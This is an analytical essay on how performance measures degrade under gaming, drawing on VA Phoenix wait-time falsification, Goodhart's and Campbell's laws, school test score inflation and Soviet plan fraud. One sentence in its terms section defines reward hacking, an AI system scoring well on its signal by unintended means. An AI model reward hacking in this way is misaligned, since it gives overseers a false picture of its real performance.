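# Gradual and sudden failure of performance measures under gaming: school tests, Soviet quotas, police statistics and AI systems

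## How a measure fails, and what gradual and sudden failure mean

A performance measure is a number people use to judge work they cannot easily observe. School authorities judge teaching by test scores, health ministries judge hospitals by waiting times, and AI developers train systems to raise a score. When someone's pay, job or reputation depends on such a number, the number often improves even though the work does not. It is less clear how this happens over time. Distortion may grow in small steps as the stakes rise, or it may stay rare for years and then become common within months.

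The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to former members of the armed forces. Its Phoenix hospital system reported that a sample of 226 new patients in financial year 2013 had waited 24 days on average for a first primary care appointment. Inspectors checked the same appointments and found an average wait of 115 days, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014). They also found that about 84 percent of the patients had waited more than 14 days, compared with the 43 percent the hospital system reported. Phoenix managers had listed the shorter waits among their achievements for the year, which counted towards awards and pay rises.

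Much of the manipulation was done through data entry. A patient's recorded wait was counted from a "desired date" that a scheduler typed in. Inspectors interviewed 79 employees involved in scheduling for the VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014). Thirty said they had entered the wrong desired date, resulting in a recorded wait of zero days. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or had been instructed to, by rebooking the patient for the same day and hour and entering a later desired date.

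### The terms

The recorded wait in Phoenix is a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for something harder to observe, in this case how quickly a sick person gets to see a doctor. *Gaming* means improving the proxy's score by means that do not improve what it stands for. It ranges from narrow coaching for a test to falsification. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, gives an example from the middle of that range. The government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, who apparently had not known, that because of this target patients in many places could not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead. Practices could do this without entering false dates, but patients who wanted to be seen the following week were worse off than before. AI researchers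 call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well on its training or test signal by means its designers did not intend.

*Pressure* depends on how much an actor gains or loses by the proxy and how demanding the target is. A clinic that must see patients within 14 days is under more pressure than one that has 30, even if the bonus is the same. An actor has *opportunity* when there is a usable loophole, the actor knows about it, and the chance of being caught is low. The desired-date field was a loophole, but a scheduler also had to know how to use it and expect to get away with it. Bevan and Hood expect the extent of gaming to depend on "a mixture of motive and opportunity", which is sensible but doesn't settle which of the two usually matters more.

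Someone who sees only the proxy cannot tell whether gaming has occurred. When a hospital reports that it has met its target, Bevan and Hood point out, the ministry may be seeing good work, good work achieved by neglecting whatever the ministry does not measure, compliance with the letter of the target that defeats its purpose, or a failure that someone has hidden by altering the data. The reported figure is the same in each case. Telling them apart requires an *audit measure*, a second measure of the same thing with few rewards or penalties attached. At Phoenix, the inspectors' own reading of the records served as the audit measure. Hospital counts of assault victims can serve as one for police crime figures, as *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) argues in the case of New York.

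The *gap* is the difference between the change shown by the proxy and the change shown by the audit measure. It compares changes because two measures of the same thing seldom start at the same level, often for innocent reasons such as different rules about when a wait begins. The Phoenix comparison covers a single year, so it gives a difference in levels (91 days) but no gap. Gaming may not account for all of the 91 days. The inspectors attributed most of the discrepancy to the time between a veteran's request and the creation of an appointment, and an office that is behind on its paperwork will also produce such delays.

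*Proxy collapse* is the point at which further rises in the proxy no longer indicate any rise in what it stands for. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes much the same condition, in which people use a metric so heavily that further optimization is "ineffective or harmful". The proxy and what it stands for can diverge long before that. If recorded waits fall by ten days while true waits fall by six, the record overstates the improvement, but a manager who relies on it will still be right that waits fell.

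### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two statements from the mid-1970s stand behind most later writing on the subject, and they suggest different shapes.

Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, stated his law in 1976, in a paper on how to find out whether social programmes work. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, in a passage that Eterno and colleagues quote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added that the indicator would also be more likely to distort the processes it was meant to monitor. Campbell offered the law as a pessimistic one, at least for the United States, and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

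One of his anecdotes, about Chicago, bears on both pressure and opportunity. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count there, while the census had few safeguards, which anyone could easily have evaded. Yet people in the region distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census. Campbell explained that jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. On his account, strong pressure led people to manipulate the votes despite the precautions, and they left the census alone because there was little pressure to change it. This is thin evidence, because it compares the reputations of two measures in one city and does not follow one measure as the stakes rise.

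Campbell's wording, "the more ... the more", means that distortion rises with pressure, but it doesn't specify the shape of the relation. A straight line would fit, and so, roughly, would a curve that stays almost flat over a wide range and then climbs steeply. The wording also doesn't specify whether a measure under constant pressure will hold steady or decay over time.

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975 that, in the wording of his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He was talking about the money supply. Economists at the Bank had estimated a demand-for-money function, which describes how much money people and firms would hold at given incomes, prices and interest rates,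 and it had looked stable. The Bank used that finding as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on lending in 1971. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalled, "'My' demand-for-money function broke down within a couple of years."

The Bank's own economists dated the break quite closely. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, fitted an equation for broad money (cash and bank deposits, including interest-bearing ones) to data up to the third quarter of 1971. The equation underpredicted growth in nine of the next ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was too large to put down to chance. Hacche cites a reviewer who had written in 1971 that changes in such relations had been "slow rather than sudden", and calls the new shift "somewhat sudden".

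It is doubtful whether this was gaming, because no bank earned a bonus for the size of the money supply. Both Hacche and Goodhart trace much of the break to the 1971 reform, which freed banks to compete for large deposits by offering better interest rates. Goodhart adds that the competition became so strong that some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing their loans, which raised the measured money supply without any matching activity in the economy. In the terms above, a change of rules had created an opportunity. Goodhart thought control had something to do with the break because, across countries, the relation broke down worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen to watch.

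Goodhart's wording suggests that a regularity fails suddenly once someone puts pressure on it, while Campbell's suggests gradual failure. The version most people now quote is even more abrupt. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* notes that Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Not much should be inferred from the exact wording of any of these statements. Goodhart calls his own remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and he left out the words "tend to" when he repeated it in 1997.

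### Three curves

People who say that gaming "crept in" or "exploded" may have any of three graphs in mind.

A researcher can plot gaming against pressure by comparing offices that face different stakes at the same time, or the same office before and after the stakes change. A steady slope means each increase in pressure brings a little more gaming. A flat line with a step in it means gaming jumps at a threshold.

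Another curve plots gaming against time while pressure stays fixed. If it rises, something other than pressure must explain the increase. Staff may have learned a trick from colleagues, honest ways of improving may have run out, or people may have noticed that nobody checks any more.

The remaining graph plots public knowledge of gaming against time. Its shape depends on journalists, whistleblowers and inspectors at least as much as on the people gaming the measure.

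The first two are easy to confuse because pressure often rises over time. If a ministry doubles a bonus in March and false entries double by April, the rise is fast, but it is proportional to the increase in pressure. The two central terms therefore refer to pressure as well as time. *Gradual growth* is gaming that increases in small steps as pressure or time increases. A *sudden outbreak* is a large rise in gaming that follows little or no change in pressure. The April rise is not a sudden outbreak, because it followed a large increase in pressure.

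Even with good data, people can describe the same series in opposite ways. The invented figures below give the percentage of patients a clinic sees within 14 days, first according to the clinic's own records and then according to an independent survey of patients.

| Year | Clinic records (proxy) | Patient survey (audit measure) | Change in proxy since year 1 | Change in audit measure since year 1 | Gap |
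|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 58 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 68 | 61 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 72 | 63 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 76 | 63 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 80 | 63 | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The gap for year 4 is the rise in the clinic's records since year 1 (72 − 60 = 12) minus the rise in the survey (63 − 55 = 8), or 4 points. Comparing the rises removes the five-point difference between the two measures in year 1.

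An analyst who has the survey only for years 1 and 6 will find a gap of 12 points over five years, an average of 2.4 a year, and may call that slow. An analyst who has the survey for every year will see the gap double between years 3 and 4 and again by year 5. An analyst who cares only about proxy collapse will see a sharp break, because three of every four points gained in years 2 and 3 were real, but only two of four in year 4 and none after that. None of this shows in the clinic's records, which rise by exactly four points every year.

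The survey's precision also affects when gaming seems to begin. If the survey can detect only gaps of more than 3 points, it will miss the gaps in years 2 and 3, and gaming will seem to begin in year 4. The table also doesn't show whether the pressure on the clinic changed. If the ministry doubled the clinic's bonus at the start of year 5, the widening gap could be a response to higher stakes. If the pressure didn't change, the widening needs a different explanation.

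### Onset, spread and exposure

Gaming is also hard to date. *Onset* is when it first occurs, *spread* is when others take it up, and *exposure* is when outsiders learn of it, but newspapers usually give only the date of exposure.

Phoenix became a national story in the spring of 2014, around the time of a congressional hearing on 9 April, but the problem was years older. The VA Office of Inspector General had issued 18 public reports since 2005 on faulty scheduling and long waits in the VA's hospitals. In April 2010 a senior VA official sent out a memorandum headed "Inappropriate Scheduling Practices". The regional director found Phoenix in breach of the scheduling rules in January 2012 and again in May 2013.

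The count of places involved is just as misleading. In May 2014 the inspectors had work under way or planned at 42 VA facilities; by August, the VA Office of Inspector General reported, they had opened investigations at 93 sites. The increase reflects how fast inspectors opened investigations, though on a chart it would look as if the falsification itself were spreading quickly. Neither number shows when staff at any of these places first entered a false date.

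Gaming may also stay hidden for longer because the people best placed to find it would rather not look. *Goodhart's law* mentions that authorities who set a target often want to show that it has been met, and may hold back from acting when they notice manipulation.

### Three views

Three views of the process lead to different expectations.

- **Gaming rises with pressure.** Higher stakes or harder targets bring more of it, and it should stay roughly level while the stakes do. School test scores are the best documented case.
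- **Gaming breaks out and is copied.** Someone finds a loophole and others follow, with little or no change in pressure. Bevan and Hood call this a "Gresham's law", after the old rule that bad money drives out good: honest managers learn what honesty costs them and start to game as well. Soviet production quotas are the test here.
- **Gaming comes late.** It takes hold once honest gains have run out or checks have lapsed, so the audit measure should rise with the proxy for some time and then level off, as in the table. Police crime statistics supply the case.

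Any of these explanations could fit Phoenix. Staff were under pressure, because the 14-day goal was in their performance contracts and the hospital's director was running a campaign to improve access called the "Wildly Important Goal". Inspectors found similar tricks at many other facilities, which might mean that facilities copied one another or only that the loophole was obvious. A check also lapsed in May 2013, when a senior VA official waived that year's requirement that directors certify their compliance with the scheduling rules. The waiver came sixteen months after the regional director's first adverse finding, so it cannot have started the trouble in Phoenix, though it may have prolonged it. A comparison that covers one year cannot show which of the other explanations is right.

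## The view that gaming grows with pressure: school test scores

Someone who has to report a number can reach it by doing the work, by misreporting, or by mixing the two. If people choose the easiest mixture, harder targets and bigger rewards should bring more work and more misreporting. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a study of false accounting among Soviet managers, argues that work and deception each become harder the more a manager does of them, so complete honesty is never the best choice and every manager lies to some extent.

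### The proportional model

Suppose a manager must report an output of q, of which x is real and d is false, so x + d = q. Producing the real output takes a·x²/2 in effort, and reporting the false output brings b·d²/2 in trouble and risk. Because of the squares, each additional unit of either kind adds more than the one before. The last real unit adds about a·x in effort, and the last false unit adds about b·d in trouble and risk.

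To find the cheapest mixture, write x as q − d. The total cost is then a·(q − d)²/2 + b·d²/2. It is lowest where one more false unit would cost exactly as much as the work it saves, that is, where b·d = a·(q − d). Solving for d gives

d = a·q/(a + b)

For an honest manager, the last unit of work would be a burden of about a·q, while a first lie would be almost no burden. So everyone in the model lies a little, and the lies grow in proportion to the quota.

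With a = 1 and b = 3, a quarter of every report is false. A manager with a quota of 100 produces 75 units and invents 25, at a total cost of 3,750, whereas producing all 100 would cost 5,000. If the ministry raises the quota to 120, the manager produces 90 and invents 30, so the proxy rises by 20 but real output rises by only 15. Pressure can also come from pay. If the ministry drops the quota and pays r for each unit reported, the manager produces r/a and invents r/b, so raising pay by a fifth increases both real and invented output by a fifth.

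Proxy collapse never happens in this model, since three quarters of any increase is real however high the quota goes. Lying also doesn't grow with time. At a constant quota, the manager invents 25 units in the first year and 25 in the tenth. Lying grows smoothly with the quota because a very small lie carries almost no penalty. If every lie, however small, carried a fixed penalty such as a bad conscience, managers would report honestly up to some quota and then begin with a sizeable lie.

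Harrison looks for evidence on stakes in a 2009 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that asked companies about economic crime and executive pay. Of the 499 firms that gave senior executives no performance-related pay, 6.6 percent had experienced accounting fraud over the year. The figure was 10.5 percent among the 1,805 firms where performance determined up to half of executives' pay, and 15.5 percent among the 310 firms where it determined more than half.

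The result is in the direction the model predicts. But firms choose their own pay schemes, and those that rely heavily on bonuses may differ in other ways that make fraud more likely. The last group contains only about 48 firms with fraud. The survey also counts firms that knew of a case rather than measuring the amount of false accounting.

Another result from the same survey fits the model poorly. In the model, a rises when honest results become harder to achieve, and people lie more. With a = 2 instead of 1, the manager with a quota of 100 would invent 40 units instead of 25. The survey took place during a recession, but firms with falling sales reported accounting fraud about as often as the others (11.7 percent against 10.9 percent). Boards may have lowered their targets when sales fell, but Harrison gives no figures on that.

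### How teachers can raise scores

Schools offer better evidence on whether gaming grows with pressure, because researchers can often compare scores on the high-stakes test with scores on another test of the same subject.

Any test covers a small sample of its subject, and the score is useful only if performance on the sample is a fair guide to the rest. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, describes how teachers can raise the score while making it a worse guide. The mildest way is to *reallocate* teaching time. This makes the maths score misleading when teachers shift time within maths, away from topics the test leaves out, but not when they move hours from history to maths. New York's eighth-grade curriculum of 2005 had a standard on the angles formed by parallel and intersecting lines, and another on representing numerical information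 in several ways. In the first four years of the testing programme, the test covered the first standard six times and never covered the second. A class that spends its time on angles does get better at them, so this is a borderline case of gaming, but the class's score exaggerates how much maths it has learned.

*Coaching* targets specific features of the questions that have little to do with the subject, such as their format or the way examiners award marks. Over four years, New York's seventh-grade test included five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation, and four of them asked for the largest of four numbers. A teacher could tell pupils to pick the number with the largest exponent and, if there was a tie, the one with the larger number in front. Koretz points out that pupils could do this without knowing what an exponent is.

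The most serious method is *cheating*. Teachers in Chicago and Atlanta changed pupils' answers, and graders in New York added points to exam papers just below the pass mark so that they would pass.

In the proportional model, each of these methods would have its own cost b. This would be low for reallocation, because education authorities often encourage teachers to work from old test questions, and high for cheating, which can end a career. A teacher facing a higher target would use more of every method but rely mostly on those with a low b.

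Reallocation and coaching also require a predictable test and teachers who know how to exploit it. That opportunity varies between places. Koretz reports that over three years, New York's eighth-grade maths tests covered 58 percent of the state's standards, while those in Massachusetts covered 90 percent. Keeping questions similar from year to year is cheaper for test makers and makes scores easier to compare, and parents and teachers protest when a test with serious consequences contains surprises.

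### A district that changed its test

The earliest direct evidence of inflated scores comes from a large, poor urban school district in the United States. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied the district in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* and promised not to name it. They had reason to, because another of their main districts had pulled out weeks before testing over the political risk.

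Until the spring of 1986 the district used one commercial multiple-choice test, and from 1987 it used a similar one. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in randomly chosen classrooms at 36 schools. The scores below are "grade equivalents" for the median school. A score of 3.7 is average for the time of year when the district tested its third-graders, and a difference of 0.1 corresponds to about a month of schooling.

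| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Maths scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed. Some of this fall was not due to gaming, because the publisher of the new test had compared pupils with a more recent and higher-scoring national sample. Four years after the old test was last used, official scores had returned to their earlier level, but on the old test the median school was about four months behind its 1986 result. After adjusting for the age of the national samples, Koretz and colleagues put the old test's result at 3.7, about six months below the new test's.

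In 1990, about 750 pupils took both tests. The typical pupil stood at the 67th national percentile in maths on the new test and the 51st on the old. Because the same pupils took both, differences between groups of pupils cannot explain the gap.

Scores on the old test may have fallen since 1986 because the children of 1990 knew less maths, or because years of teaching to that test had inflated the 1986 scores too and the inflation faded once teachers turned to the new one. The study cannot fully separate these explanations, because nobody had given the 1986 pupils a low-stakes test. For the same reason, it shows only a difference in levels, not a gap in the strict sense. The second explanation seems more likely, given how much better the 1990 pupils did on whichever test their teachers had prepared them for. Changes in who attended the schools do not explain the decline, since the share of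 minority pupils hardly changed on average.

The district published each school's median score, and teachers felt that they had to raise it. But Koretz says they faced no tangible sanctions, and he calls the setting "quite low-stakes" by later standards. He does not see this as an objection to the view, because what matters to him is whether teachers perceive pressure. That seems right, but it makes the view harder to test. A researcher can look up the size of a bonus but has to interview teachers to learn how much pressure they felt, and can always suppose that it was high wherever scores turn out to be inflated.

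The results also vary more than a response to district-wide pressure would. Reading scores dropped by eight months when the test changed and had regained only one month by 1990, although the same schools faced the same publicity. In maths, 5 of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one, one of them more than three years lower, while another 5 did slightly better on the old test. The new test's scale exaggerates the extremes by stretching out high scores, but some schools had still clearly responded far more than others.

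### Kentucky and Texas

The stakes were much higher in Kentucky, which in the early 1990s began to reward and punish schools according to changes in their scores on a new state test. The legislature had required this test to follow the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that takes a sample of pupils in each state and produces no scores for individual schools. That made NAEP an unusually good check on the state results. Between 1992 and 1994, Koretz reports, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average pupil above roughly 77 percent of the original group. NAEP scores did not rise. In maths, gains over three years of the programme were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

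Kentucky's NAEP reading scores did rise later, between 1994 and 1998. Critics suspected that the state had excluded pupils with disabilities from the test. Education Week (1999) reported that a review for the federal statistics agency concluded that the exclusions had a "modest" effect and that the increase was "clearly significant" even in the worst case. The inflated gains therefore seem to have come first and some real ones later. If schools turned to gaming only after running out of honest ways to improve, one would expect the opposite order.

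In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so much that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state test with NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, which was similar to the national gain.

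In fourth-grade maths, by contrast, Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well ahead of the rest of the country, though their gains on the state test were much larger. Schools had both taught more maths and inflated their scores, as the proportional model predicts.

Texas also offers some evidence on how gaming varied between schools under different amounts of pressure. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on the state test, and by 1998 the difference between black and white pupils' scores was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP, where it had widened slightly. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils, where the pressure may be greatest, did more drilling for the test. They cite other research in which teachers at low-performing schools reported more test preparation. If so, schools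 under more pressure gamed the test more.

The 1991 study does not support this idea. Koretz and colleagues had expected more score inflation among low-scoring minority pupils, but found almost no relation between a school's ethnic make-up or poverty and the change in its scores on the old test. This may not mean much, because most schools in the sample had large minority enrolments, so there were few other schools to compare them with.

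Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But schools' average scores on the state test had almost no relation to their averages on the other three. Individual pupils' scores on the state test matched their scores on the other tests reasonably well. One explanation is that some schools had inflated their state scores much more than others, which would change how schools ranked against each other but not how pupils ranked within a school. The 20 schools were not representative of Texas, and Klein and colleagues are reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

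*Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) compared the Texas state test with NAEP question by question to see why pupils had gained more on the state test. Among fourth-graders, differences in the skills and formats that the tests emphasised accounted for the larger gains. That fits reallocation and coaching, but it also fits teachers properly teaching the state's own curriculum. Some other obvious differences, such as NAEP's open-ended questions and its use of calculators and rulers, did not explain the larger gains. Among eighth-graders, the differences in skills and formats did not explain the trend either, and the cause of their extra gains remains unclear.

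### Lax security, low effort and other objections

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, blames inflated scores on lax security and cheating rather than high stakes. The dispute goes back to 1987, when John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, found that elementary schools in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. The finding became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Phelps argues that researchers who took it as a warning about high-stakes testing were mistaken, because only one of the tests Cannell examined had consequences set by the state for pupils, teachers or schools. Districts bought and gave the other tests, sometimes marked them, and could use the same questions year after year. Superintendents wanted good results for their press releases, and little prevented them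 from inflating the scores.

Part of this disagreement is over the meaning of "high stakes". Phelps reserves the term for consequences in law or regulation, while Koretz applies it to anything that makes teachers feel they must raise scores. But a superintendent who fears embarrassment is under some pressure, so Phelps is describing weak pressure combined with ample opportunity for gaming. This still challenges the proportional view, because it would mean that a lot of gaming can occur under low pressure.

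Phelps tries to settle the matter with Cannell's data. He measures inflation by taking how far a state's scores stood above the national midpoint and subtracting the state's lead on NAEP. Wisconsin, for instance, was 20.3 points above the midpoint and 14 points ahead on NAEP, so its inflation was 6.3 points.

| States | Number of states | Average inflation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| With a high-stakes test | 13 | 11.4 |
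| Without one | 12 | 8.2 |
| Lax test security | 12 | 10.6 |
| Moderate security | 5 | 9.7 |
| Tight security | 6 | 8.9 |

The difference between states with and without high stakes is not statistically significant, and Phelps concludes that lax security is the source of the inflation. Yet the difference between lax and tight security is only 1.7 points, about half the difference by stakes. Most states with tight security also had a high-stakes test, and most with lax security did not, so if tight security reduces inflation, the comparison by stakes understates the effect of stakes. More fundamentally, a state's high-stakes test was usually not the commercial test in Cannell's data, so the table does not show what happens when the stakes attached to a given test rise. The table covers too few states, and its measure is too rough, to settle the question either way.

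Phelps also argues from the same data that if pressure causes inflation, it should be worst in the grades just before a high-school graduation exam. In 13 of 17 states with high-stakes tests, scores on the commercial tests were less inflated in the higher grades, and in none were they more inflated. But a graduation exam puts pressure on teachers to raise results on that exam. They have no particular reason to inflate scores on the commercial tests, and the exam may even draw their attention away from them.

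Phelps also doubts that coaching can achieve much. He cites a review of 21 studies in which courses for the SAT, the American college admission test, raised scores by only 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in maths. But these courses are short, and the students who take them have already spent years at school. A teacher who rearranges a year of lessons around a test has much more scope to raise scores, and the differences found in the 1991 district and in Kentucky are too large for a short course to produce.

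Koretz and colleagues have some evidence that cheating did not cause those differences in the 1991 district. A few weeks after the official testing, they gave a sample of pupils a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same kind. If teachers had leaked the official questions or altered answers on a large scale, these pupils should have done worse on the parallel form. Their scores on it were within a month of schooling, or two percentile points, of their official scores. Recent practice may have helped them a little and hidden a small loss, but it is unlikely to have hidden a loss of six or seven months.

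The parallel form also answers a common objection to low-stakes tests, that pupils do not try hard when nothing depends on the result. If low effort had caused the poor scores on the old test, pupils should have done badly on the researchers' parallel form as well. For NAEP, Klein and colleagues argue instead that pupils may well try less hard than on the state test, but the trend is still right as long as their effort stays about the same each year. This argument would fail if pupils had gradually stopped trying on NAEP, which Klein and colleagues think unlikely but do not test.

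The remaining objection is that two maths tests may diverge because they cover different maths. Studies of score inflation do not control for this, according to a critical commentary in the Nonpartisan Education Review. Linn (2001), in *Assessments and Accountability (Condensed version)*, concedes that a divergence does not prove NAEP right and the state test wrong. The objection has little force in Kentucky, where the state test had to follow NAEP's framework. In other states, its force depends on what people want to learn from a score. Koretz imagines an employer near Washington who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia, which each have their own standards. The employer will want them all to be able to use the same maths, so a gain that appears only on Virginia's test is not much help.

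### Pressure or practice

Even if stakes cause score inflation, they do not explain its timing. Nothing in the 1991 study suggests that the stakes in the district changed between 1987 and 1990. Yet maths scores rose by the equivalent of six months of schooling, mostly between the new test's first and second years. Under the proportional model, inflation should have reached its full level at once and stayed there.

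In *Testing's Ups and Downs Predictable* (Hoff, 2000), Linn and Koretz describe a cycle in which scores on a new test start low, rise quickly for a couple of years, level off and then slip. Politicians lose patience and bring in another test, and the cycle begins again. A graph of scores across several tests looks like the teeth of a saw. Koretz called the pattern "pretty much universal". In Washington state, the share of fourth-graders who met the maths standard rose from 21.4 percent in 1997 to 37.3 percent in 1999. In Maryland, the pass rate rose from 31.7 percent in 1993 to 44.1 percent in 1998, and scores dipped slightly the following year.

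Not all of the early rise is gaming. Maryland's test asked pupils to carry out experiments and other tasks that teachers at first found hard to explain, so the first year's scores were probably too low. Linn attributes the levelling off to schools doing the easy things first. Further progress would take smaller classes or better teachers, which cost money.

The proportional model can fit the cycle if practice makes gaming easier. Suppose a is 1, the target is 100, and b is 9 when a test is new. The false part is then 10. As teachers learn what the test contains, b falls to 3 and the false part rises to 25, with no change in pressure. It stops rising when teachers have nothing left to learn, and a new test raises b again. In this version, pressure affects how much gaming a school eventually does, and practice affects how quickly it reaches that level.

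It is less certain that scores always level off. UCLA's *Data on the Plateau or Leveling Off Effect of Achievement Test Scores* describes inflation in the first few years, followed by flat averages, as the usual pattern. In 2009 the Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, checked this against 55 trends in state test results from 16 states. Each trend covered at least six years between 1999 and 2008, and none of the states had changed its test or lowered its pass mark. *Study Disputes ‘Plateau Effect’ in Test Scores* (Sawchuk, 2009) reports that 15 of the trends reached a plateau, 21 rose steadily and 19 zigzagged upwards. The largest gains did not consistently come in the early years, according to a summary in Education Research Report (2009). In the three states with longer records, gains generally levelled off, but only after nine or ten years.

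So Koretz's "universal" was too strong, at least for that decade. Jack Jennings, the group's president, suggested that earlier studies had found plateaus because states in the 1980s and 1990s often reused their questions, which made it easy to prepare pupils for them. States later came under pressure to write new questions each year. If teachers then had to learn a test's style from changing questions, they may have taken longer to learn it.

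The 55 trends are a weak test of the view, however, because they are all proxies for learning. Bruce Fuller, an education researcher at Berkeley, told Sawchuk that such gains had generally not appeared on NAEP. A steady rise could therefore reflect either steady learning or coaching that improved every year.

The trends also show the percentage of pupils who passed, which can make steady improvement look uneven. If the average pupil improves by a tenth of a standard deviation a year, the pass rate will rise by about four points when half of the pupils already pass, but by fewer than two when nine in ten do. This alone may explain some plateaus. A test's design can also keep results flat. Jeanne Sinclair, an education researcher who completed a study of the current Texas exam in 2024, found that the share of pupils who answered each question correctly was oddly steady from year to year. The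 exam's technical documents suggested to Sinclair that it ranks pupils against one another more than it checks them against a fixed standard. If so, flat results in Texas would not mean that learning or gaming had stopped.

The best evidence that pressure contributes to gaming comes from dates when the stakes changed. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required states to raise their scores regularly over 12 years. In about a third of the 55 trends, the largest gain came in 2003–04, when testing under the law was fully in place. Many of these testing programmes were already several years old, so the introduction of a new test is unlikely to explain the timing. The law's rising targets may also help explain why so many trends kept climbing, since the pressure on schools was not constant in those years.

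Chicago is a similar case on a smaller scale. The city introduced an accountability policy in its schools in 1996–97, and Jacob's *Accountability Incentives and Behavior* found that maths and reading scores then rose sharply. Koretz lists the published version of this study among those that found larger gains on the high-stakes test than on another test. The quick rise does not count as a sudden outbreak, because it followed a large change in the stakes. The 2003–04 gains are weaker evidence, because without NAEP scores for the same states and years nobody can tell how much of them was inflation.

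Each of these cases covers one period of lower stakes and one of higher stakes. They show that the level of pressure matters, but two points are not enough to establish whether gaming grows in a straight line with pressure, as in the model. To test that, researchers would need an audit measure at several levels of pressure, ideally in the same schools.

The American test designer E. F. Lindquist allowed for both causes in 1951, when little depended on test scores. He warned that the "widespread and continued use of a test" would by itself make it a poorer guide to what pupils knew, because of the rewards and penalties for high and low scores. Continued use gives teachers time to learn, and Koretz cites research in which pupils improved most on the kinds of question that had carried the most marks in earlier years, as one would expect if teachers were studying past papers.

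Commercial publishers sell test-preparation materials, and state and local education agencies hand them out, so teachers do not have to work this out for themselves. One book for the Massachusetts tests advised pupils to memorise the most common whole-number ratios of the sides of right-angled triangles, such as 3:4:5, so that they could answer questions on Pythagoras' theorem without understanding it. Any teacher who bought the book learned this trick, however much or little pressure there was at their school.

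## The view that gaming breaks out and is copied: Soviet production quotas

A trick can also spread from person to person without a publisher. False reports by Soviet managers are a good case for testing whether gaming spreads mainly this way, because Communist Party investigators left files on them covering twenty years.

Almost every Soviet factory and farm had a plan, which was a monthly or yearly output quota. The Politburo, the party's highest committee, set the priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. According to Harrison, a factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200 percent. A director at 99 percent of plan therefore had far more to gain from a small lie than one at 101 percent.

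Managers covered shortfalls with *pripiski*, or "add-ons", which were fictional output in their reports. They seldom claimed much more than they needed, because planners would have raised the next quota. In the 16 cases where Harrison knows the reported figure, the lowest was 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9 percent. The plan had the force of law, so padding a report was a crime. The CIA noted in an article on the validity of Soviet economic statistics that managers risked their careers and stiff jail terms by padding reports, usually because of the production goal set from above.

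Managers who padded their output figures usually needed help. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, describes an enterprise that reports 100 tons of steel and delivers 70. The buyer is 30 tons short and has every reason to complain, unless the seller can win its cooperation. A successful fraud therefore drew in buyers, colleagues and local officials, who all learned how it worked. Managers relied on "acquaintance and contacts", abbreviated in Russian as "ZiS", which was also a brand of luxury car.

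### Equal cheating

Western economists who estimated Soviet growth needed to know whether managers lied more in some years than in others. Suppose true output rises from 100 one year to 105 the next. If managers add 10 percent in both years, reported output rises from 110 to 115.5, and reported growth is the correct 5 percent. If they add 10 percent in the first year and 15 percent in the second, reported output rises from 110 to 120.75, and reported growth is almost 10 percent.

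In 1956 the economist Alec Nove argued that there was "no reason to suppose" that managers falsified more in one year than in another, a claim that became known as the law of "equal cheating". In 1960 the economist Gregory Grossman complained that this law occupied an "unmerited throne". He and later Stephen Shenfield suggested that managers would pad their reports more when the plan was more ambitious. Their suggestion applies the view that gaming rises with pressure to a whole economy.

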